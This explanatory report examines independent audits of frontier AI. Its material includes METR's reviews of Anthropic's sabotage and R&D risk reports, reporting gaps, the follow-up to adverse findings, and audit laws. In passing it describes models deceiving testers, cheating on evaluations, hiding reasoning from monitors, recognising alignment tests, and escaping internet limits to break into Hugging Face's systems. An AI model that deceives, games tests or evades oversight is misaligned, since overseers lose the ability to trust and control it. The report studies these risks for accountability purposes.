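| The access the auditor got, and any that the company refused | The auditor looked for internal problems and found none |
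| Every test, with the number of attempts | Ten clean trials are as reassuring as 10,000 |
| Results with and without safeguards | A dangerous model is harmless because its filter works |
| The assurance level | Somebody checked the facts that the auditor took on trust |
| Who paid, in money or in kind | The auditor had nothing to lose by being strict |
| Redactions, who made them and whether they matter | The published evidence is all the evidence |
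| Disagreements that remain | The auditor accepts the company's reasoning as well as its conclusion |
| The conditions under which the finding expires | The finding holds until somebody withdraws it |

Most of these items take a sentence or two, and a company can hardly call the dates or the source of the fee trade secrets. Providing results with and without safeguards takes more work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why readers need both, using four models that are now old. The researchers couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to pass its filters. They then reworded the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

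OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored highest on knowledge, answering 70–75% of the questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45% correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and o1 and Gemini with fewer than 15%. Readers need both results, because o1 would seem as worrying as GPT-4o on knowledge alone and as safe as Gemini on compliance alone. A criminal who got past o1's safeguards would have a more knowledgeable assistant than one who got past Gemini's.

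### What developers leave out of their own reports

Auditors often start from the developer's published test results, so gaps in those results can carry over into the audit. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, lists what a developer should publish about its tests for chemical and biological dangers. The list covers the purpose of each test, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, a human or other baseline, and the results and their interpretation.

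*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025 and came out before STREAM. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria partly or fully, but each company's best-documented test met far fewer. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. None of the reports included a sample question, full details of the elicitation, or a description of the results that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

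Some of the omissions changed what the scores seemed to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

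OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using an easier format with a single correct answer. In the harder format that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference the easier format didn't show. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether it measured recall of facts or the ability to plan.

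In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report several things that STREAM's first version doesn't list separately, including each test's budget and how they checked for cheating. One example in the playbook is METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating.

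### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on its planned redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

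METR read the unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's teams, and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately fail a test. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

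| Item | What METR's 2025 review contains |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Anthropic's definition of sabotage and nine ways it could happen, but no figure for acceptable risk |
| Systems and versions | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, without dated releases |
| Dates | Work from 20 August 2025, on a text that Anthropic shared on 26 October |
| Access | A detailed list, including compute estimates that METR couldn't verify |
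| Tests | None run specially for the review; METR used Anthropic's results and its own earlier measurements |
| With and without safeguards | A description of safeguards, but no paired results |
| Assurance level | None |
| Who paid | Nothing |
| Redactions | Their subject, the reasons for them and their importance |
| Disagreements | Three significant and nine minor ones, each explained |
| Expiry | Limits on which later models the conclusion covers, but no end date |

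The review is excellent on access, redactions and disagreements, which are the items a company has most reason to withhold. Most of what it omits would have been easy to include. One sentence could have covered the donations and free model use that METR discloses on its website. The review also doesn't state its assurance level, which Brundage and colleagues later placed at AAL-1.

METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing any reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication. That is good, but METR published only the final version, so outsiders can't see most of the weaknesses it found.

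METR judged most of the redactions immaterial to its assessment. The exceptions concerned how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said in its public report what kind of information was missing. Readers got the list of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers.

### Agreement with the conclusion but not the evidence

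METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk reports, and these reviews show why readers need more than the auditor's overall verdict. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections were that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and that Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This time METR published both its original review and an updated one, so anyone can see that Anthropic's revisions resolved two significant issues and six minor ones.

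The gap between verdict and evidence was wider in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had outgrown most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50%, so the survey would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%.

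Anthropic followed up with five employees who had first given a different answer, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR treated this miscount as a significant issue. METR still accepted the conclusion, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The summary "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be accurate, but readers would probably take it as an endorsement of the survey.

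By November 2026, the difficulty was that METR couldn't publish all its evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The supporting work is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR disclosed this at the top of the page and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

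*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but someone who read only that statement could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3.

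In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on opaque judgement because the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditors to verify claims against settled methods, and because nobody can develop safety standards from verdicts whose evidence is hidden. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that some evidence would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators with deep access should share what evidence they can and their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is right that some evidence has to stay private. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which strengthens Cotra's case, because other experts might have read it differently. If redactions are clearly marked, readers at least know that they are relying on METR's judgement.

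### Who can stop or change a report

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers may publish research from their work if the use isn't commercial, the research reveals no confidential information, and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit it to those grounds. As they are worded, OpenAI could also refuse approval because it disliked a conclusion.

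OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model it hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and whatever testers created or discovered by using that model. If testers found a dangerous ability in a model and OpenAI then kept the model for internal use, the testers would need OpenAI's permission to publish the finding. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. One excerpt also makes the contract's terms confidential, so testers bound by it couldn't have told readers about the approval clause unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results.

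Readers sometimes learn about redactions from outside the report. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a reply to a reader's comment. They covered details of OpenAI's answers to METR's list of assumptions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

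METR's terms with AI companies have improved, though not steadily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but had no right to approve the public report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that included a veto.

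| METR's publication | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review the text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave the project silently | METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant |
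| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact any part or veto the whole review | No redactions; minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| R&D acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because the auditor knows about it while writing. The veto on the Opus 4.6 review was less harmful than it sounds, since Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. But companies could leave the Frontier Risk Report silently. If one with alarming results had withdrawn, readers would have seen a report on three companies with no sign of a fourth.

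METR is unusually candid about the informal pressures on its work. It acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a customer choosing between two developers would have wanted those comparisons.

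A reasonable contract would let the company remove only listed kinds of information from the report, such as trade secrets and instructions that could help an attacker, and only within a fixed number of days. The auditor would mark each removal and explain whether it affected a conclusion. The auditor would also keep the right to announce that the audit had started and, if it ended early, to announce that too.

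### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already makes much of this list a legal requirement in another industry. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission designates services as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors work to reasonable assurance and reach a conclusion on each of the platform's duties. Their opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" generally means that the platform complied but the auditor recommends improvements.

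The report must name the auditor, state the period covered, declare the auditor's interests, and describe the elements examined, the method and the main findings. If the auditor couldn't examine something, the report must explain why. METR's 2025 review lacked several of these items. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but must send regulators the complete version and its reasons for the removals. The public has no automatic right to those reasons, so METR's readers may be better informed about redactions.

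One negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform that broke a single reporting rule can get the same overall opinion as one that ignored serious risks to children. To tell them apart, readers have to look at the conclusion for each duty.

Readers could easily misunderstand a positive audit conclusion about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user. An auditor can check both duties fairly directly, but a video platform could fulfil them and still have a default feed that steers depressed teenagers towards videos about self-harm. The Act deals with that danger separately, by requiring platforms to assess systemic risks and take "reasonable, proportionate and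 effective" measures against them. Those words leave a lot to the auditor's judgement, so a positive conclusion means little unless the auditor explains what it counted as effective.

The auditor should report the recommender's version and any later changes, how many test accounts it used, what ages and interests it gave them, and whether it saw the platform's own experiments. Without these details, a parent could take a "positive" result on the profiling option to mean that the feed is safe.

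### The expectations gap

The expectations gap is accountants' term for the difference between what readers think auditors promise and what auditors actually promise. Many people assume that a clean financial audit means there was no fraud, but the auditor has offered only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material error. Auditors may also cause some of the gap by doing less than their own standards require. Better wording in the report can correct only the part that comes from readers' mistaken expectations.

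Qualifications tend to get lost when others repeat a finding. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. The one-line summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) was that Anthropic "is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year". The summary left out "most", "likely" and "well-specified tasks", so it presented a majority judgement about one kind of ability as a fact about the whole company.

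Auditors can't prevent this entirely, but they can put the most important limits in the sentence people are most likely to quote. Jurkovic and colleagues do something similar. They open their review by stating that it was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so a reader who stops after the first paragraph still knows how much to trust it.

Take an auditor who has tested a customer-service assistant in March. A company might like to announce that "independent auditors have confirmed that our assistant is safe". The auditor could write this instead:

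"In March 2026 we sent 300 harmful requests to version 1 of the assistant. It blocked 291 of them with its safety filter on and 210 with the filter off. We did not check the company's statements about training. These results no longer apply if the company changes the model, the filter or the assistant's tools."

This takes only four sentences and avoids words like "safe", "passed" and "certified", which people easily take as a guarantee. It also shows that nine harmful requests got through, which many readers would not guess from the word "confirmed".

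Clear wording in the report won't help much if the company's marketing department writes its own version. The contract should therefore let the company advertise the audit only by quoting the auditor's conclusion in full, with a link to the report, or by using a shorter text the auditor has approved.

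## What happens after an adverse finding

An adverse finding is an audit or evaluation result showing that a system or company fails to meet the criteria or poses a credible hazard. For example, an auditor might find that nine of 300 harmful requests get past a customer-service assistant's filter. Publishing that result warns customers but doesn't repair the filter. Follow-up is the series of steps that should come next.

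| Step | For the assistant | For frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The auditor sends the company the nine requests | Contracted testers do this, but uninvited ones may not know whom to tell |
| Response with a deadline | The company has 30 days to say what it will do | Developers mostly decide whether and when to reply |
| Fix | The company changes the filter | Developers do fix flaws, sometimes within a day |
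| Retest | The auditor tries the nine requests again, and several hundred new ones | Some testers see a later version, usually because the developer offers it |
| Public record | A register links the finding to the fix and the retest | Details are scattered across developers' and evaluators' reports |
| Consequence | A customer or regulator suspends the assistant if nothing changes | Mostly bad publicity |

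The retest needs new requests because the company could block the nine exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

Reports of flaws often don't reach the company when it didn't invite the tester. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an AI industry that has no culture of reporting flaws, few programmes for receiving reports and no legal protection for outside testers. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini contrasts this with ordinary software testing, which has rules about whom to tell and when. Carlini's process for reporting AI flaws was to write a paper and put it online. A flaw in a model's API also affects every company that has built a product on that API, and it isn't clear who should warn them.

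Testers can check whether a flaw has been fixed if they see more than one version of a system. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside assessors of GPT-5 got early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates, so they could check whether a flaw had survived. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, one in February and March and another from August to October. Such rounds can show whether a company's risks have changed, but they don't retest particular fixes.

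The consequences of an adverse finding are the weakest part of the audit process. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), state laws are beginning to add penalties and compulsory audits, such as the audits Illinois will require from January 2028.

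### How often companies respond in public

The most systematic evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

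The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse. A finding counted as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. Using the developers' frameworks makes it harder for companies to dismiss the findings as irrelevant, but probably leaves out harms the frameworks ignore, such as everyday discrimination. Of the 211 findings, 179 met the criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

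The researchers counted a company's response only if the company published a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it. The response also had to be proportionate to the risk. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86.0%). They found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

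It would be a mistake to conclude that companies ignored 86% of the dangers. If every documented response fixed the flaw, then

share documented = share fixed × share of fixes documented

Companies publicly documented and attributed fixes for 14% of the significant findings. They fixed only 14% if they did this for every fix, 28% if they did it for half, and 56% if they did it for a quarter. We can't tell from the count alone which of these is right.

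A company might fix a flaw without crediting an evaluator because its own staff had already found it, or because a new model replaced the flawed one. It might also worry that describing the fix would help attackers or people who want to sue. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which assesses how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, acknowledges that it probably underestimates what companies do because it relies on public documents. It suggests surveys, interviews, incident reports and enforcement actions as further evidence.

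The 14% could also be too generous, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. Comparing results with and without safeguards would reveal this, but Bowen and colleagues found that most companies don't publish both.

The Belfer Center's own conclusion is narrower and seems right. The center found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a serious problem even if developers fixed many flaws, because a hospital choosing a chatbot can't tell whether a flaw was fixed unless the developer says so. Retesting a random sample of the 154 flaws would show roughly how many remain, though developers will have retired some of the older models.

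### Fixes before and after release

Testers who work with a developer before release can report a flaw while the model is still fairly easy to change. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic disclosed this advice in its report on the released model. It said most of the behaviour arose because the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem it said it had since largely fixed. Outsiders could therefore see both the finding and the response, but the evidence that the fix worked came from Anthropic, not from a retest by Apollo.

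Developers can also fix flaws quickly after release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts for its user. An attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day.

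Companies choose which of these cases to publicise, so we can't use them to estimate how often problems get fixed. But the cases show that a developer can credit an outside tester without publishing details that would help attackers, so the need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for publishing nothing.

Changes made after an adverse finding don't always make a model safer. When METR objected to parts of Anthropic's sabotage reports, Anthropic mostly improved the reports' arguments and evidence, which helps readers judge the risk but may not reduce it.

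The largest recent responses came after real incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Cotra writes that after a wave of such incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) to improve safety. Both companies did this voluntarily, although slowing training is a bigger sacrifice for a company than adding a filter.

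### The Gender Shades follow-up

An older audit shows the value of a retest. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that classifies faces as male or female. The software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test to see whether the companies' software had improved.

Follow-up was part of the audit's design. The auditors ran the original tests in May 2017. On 19 December they sent IBM, Microsoft and Face++ the paper without company names, and the results became public, with the companies named, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

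The retest in August 2018 added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
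| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies in the first audit. In 2018, the two newly audited companies had gaps in error rates similar to those the first three had in 2017.

This comparison can't prove that naming the companies caused the improvement. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know whether they were improving too. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random, but picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit and Amazon because police were using its software. Still, the audit probably contributed, because IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and the largest improvements were for the group it had highlighted.

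A search for public responses can miss a fix. Face++'s gap fell by 30 points, but it seemed the least responsive company in the English-language sources that the researchers searched, so a count like the Belfer Center's might well have recorded no response. If companies credited evaluators for two-thirds of their fixes, the proportion among these three companies, the Belfer Center's figures would imply that they fixed 21% of significant findings. But three companies' reactions to one famous audit are too few for a real estimate.

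The retest also shows why the auditor, rather than the company, should repeat the test. IBM's own version counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, and it gave an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

Companies may fix only what an auditor tests. In October 2019, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap in gender classification was 0.25 points at Microsoft and 0.50 at Amazon, which had released a new version after the 2018 retest. It was 19.10 at Clarifai, which had never had a public audit of this task. But in age estimation, the gaps at Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 points. A customer who saw only the gender results might have thought both companies had solved their bias problem.

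### Follow-up duties in other industries

The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies might respond more consistently if formal rules covered access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

US drug regulation has an established process for following up adverse findings. After inspecting a factory, the Food and Drug Administration gives the manufacturer a written list of any problems. The manufacturer has 15 business days to reply if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The agency publishes these letters, checks whether the manufacturer has corrected the problems, and can ask a court to seize drugs or stop production.

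US aviation regulation separates safety recommendations from orders. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. When it makes one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The Federal Aviation Administration can address a safety concern by issuing an airworthiness directive, and nobody may then fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply.

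US audit regulation rewards firms that fix problems promptly. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors, criticises a firm's quality controls, the criticism stays private if the firm fixes them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise the board publishes it. A similar rule could suit AI flaws that are dangerous to reveal. But 12 months would be far too long to leave a flaw in a chatbot, and customers would never find out how many flaws a developer had fixed.

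### Objections to compulsory fixes

Drug inspectors can check a factory against detailed manufacturing rules, but AI evaluators often lack settled methods and may raise false alarms. If 5% of systems are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest, it would correctly flag 45 of every 1,000 systems and wrongly flag 95. About two-thirds of compulsory fixes would then be for false alarms. Some fixes would make the system worse, for instance by making it refuse legitimate questions from biologists.

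The AI Security Institute has a testing plan that could reduce this problem. If quick automated tests produce a worrying result, the institute follows them with one or two weeks of more manual work, then several weeks of expert testing if the concern remains. A regulator could likewise require a deeper test before requiring a repair.

A company ordered to fix a flaw may also train its model only to pass the test. Cotra says it is already hard to tell whether companies have done this with alignment benchmarks, so passing a retest wouldn't always mean the model was safer.

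Binding rules can also discourage companies from admitting that a problem exists. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, under which crossing certain capability thresholds triggered new obligations. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, he said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". This is a good argument against letting a company judge whether it has crossed its own threshold, but a weaker one against binding rules in general. An outside auditor who depended on the company would face some of the same pressure.

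The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might repair a narrow flaw and cite the closed case as evidence of safety. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* makes the more basic criticism that these regimes let companies continue until somebody proves a system dangerous, when companies should have to prove it safe. Follow-up rules don't answer that objection, because they apply only after somebody has found a flaw.

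Because the tests are so uncertain, it makes more sense to start by requiring developers to respond to a finding than by requiring them to fix the problem. A developer would have perhaps 30 days to accept the finding, dispute it or explain why it won't act, and the evaluator would have a right to retest any fix. The finding, the reply and any retest result would go on a public register, without details that could help attackers. Regulators could reserve compulsory repairs or suspension for severe dangers that a second team had confirmed.

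## Audits required by law and audits promised by companies

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires frontier developers to have an independent audit, let alone fix what the auditor finds. Illinois will introduce the first such requirement in 2028. Until then, audits in the United States depend on what companies choose or have promised to do.

Four arrangements for AI audits are easy to confuse. In a voluntary audit, a company chooses to hire an auditor and can stop at any time. In a public pledge, a company promises an audit in advance, so people may notice if it doesn't happen. Under a legal duty, a company that doesn't get an audit breaks the law. Licensing applies to auditors and doesn't by itself require any company to hire one.

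| | Voluntary audit | Public pledge | Legal duty | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR's work at Anthropic | White House accord | Illinois's Act | California's two laws |
| Criteria | Whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk are right | Whether the company's controls work as intended | The Act, including the company's own safety framework | Working groups will develop standards |
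| Access | Similar to an employee's | Not specified | Whatever professional auditing standards require | Registration gives none |
| Independence | Conditions that Anthropic sets | "Independent", without a definition | Rules on expertise and conflicts of interest | Auditors must register |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, with redactions | None promised | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | No audit to publish |
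| Penalty for the developer | None | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

### Voluntary audits inside Anthropic

No law required the deepest access that auditors have had so far. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators with this kind of access can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff directly.

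Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, or about $200 million a year each, roughly twice the annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute. But Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. For now, Anthropic decides these things for its own evaluators and could change them, and a developer with worse results might never invite an evaluator in.

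### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers that companies should have under the accord: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

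Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause under which outsiders are to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a weak criterion because the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a monitor to check 1% of what its AI agents do, and the monitor checks 1%, the auditor could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even if that is far too little.

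The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent or qualified, so, as Desai points out, two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers sell assessments, but the argument is sound. If a three-week review for $300,000 satisfies the accord as well as a six-month audit for $1 million, a company that only wants to keep its promise will buy the review.

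In December the companies added deadlines, which Stan lists from a White House statement. (Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, and the December list names SpaceX.)

| Deadline | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, signed up an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent board members review its compliance |

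Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine, so some contracts may have to omit the audit criteria. The commitments also set no date for finishing an audit and don't include publishing it. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the audit is never completed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the signatories and some officials understood it differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility"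 for safety.

The pledge still has some value because it sets a date after which journalists and customers can ask six companies who their auditor is, and a company that can't answer will look bad. The possibility of a law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it is a weak one as long as the president opposes new rules.

### Illinois's audit duty

The Illinois legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

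Illinois's audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Act does not cover discrimination by a hiring tool.

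A developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has obeyed the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

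The developer writes much of what the auditor checks. The Act requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous and the safeguards it will then apply. The developer must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification, which makes it harder to weaken the framework quietly.

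The company must also publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, compared with three months for platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report. These requirements are much better than the accord, under which the public may see nothing.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about what an AAL-2 audit might cost, so the first fine alone would give a developer little financial reason to comply. Bad publicity and the higher fines for later violations will probably matter more.

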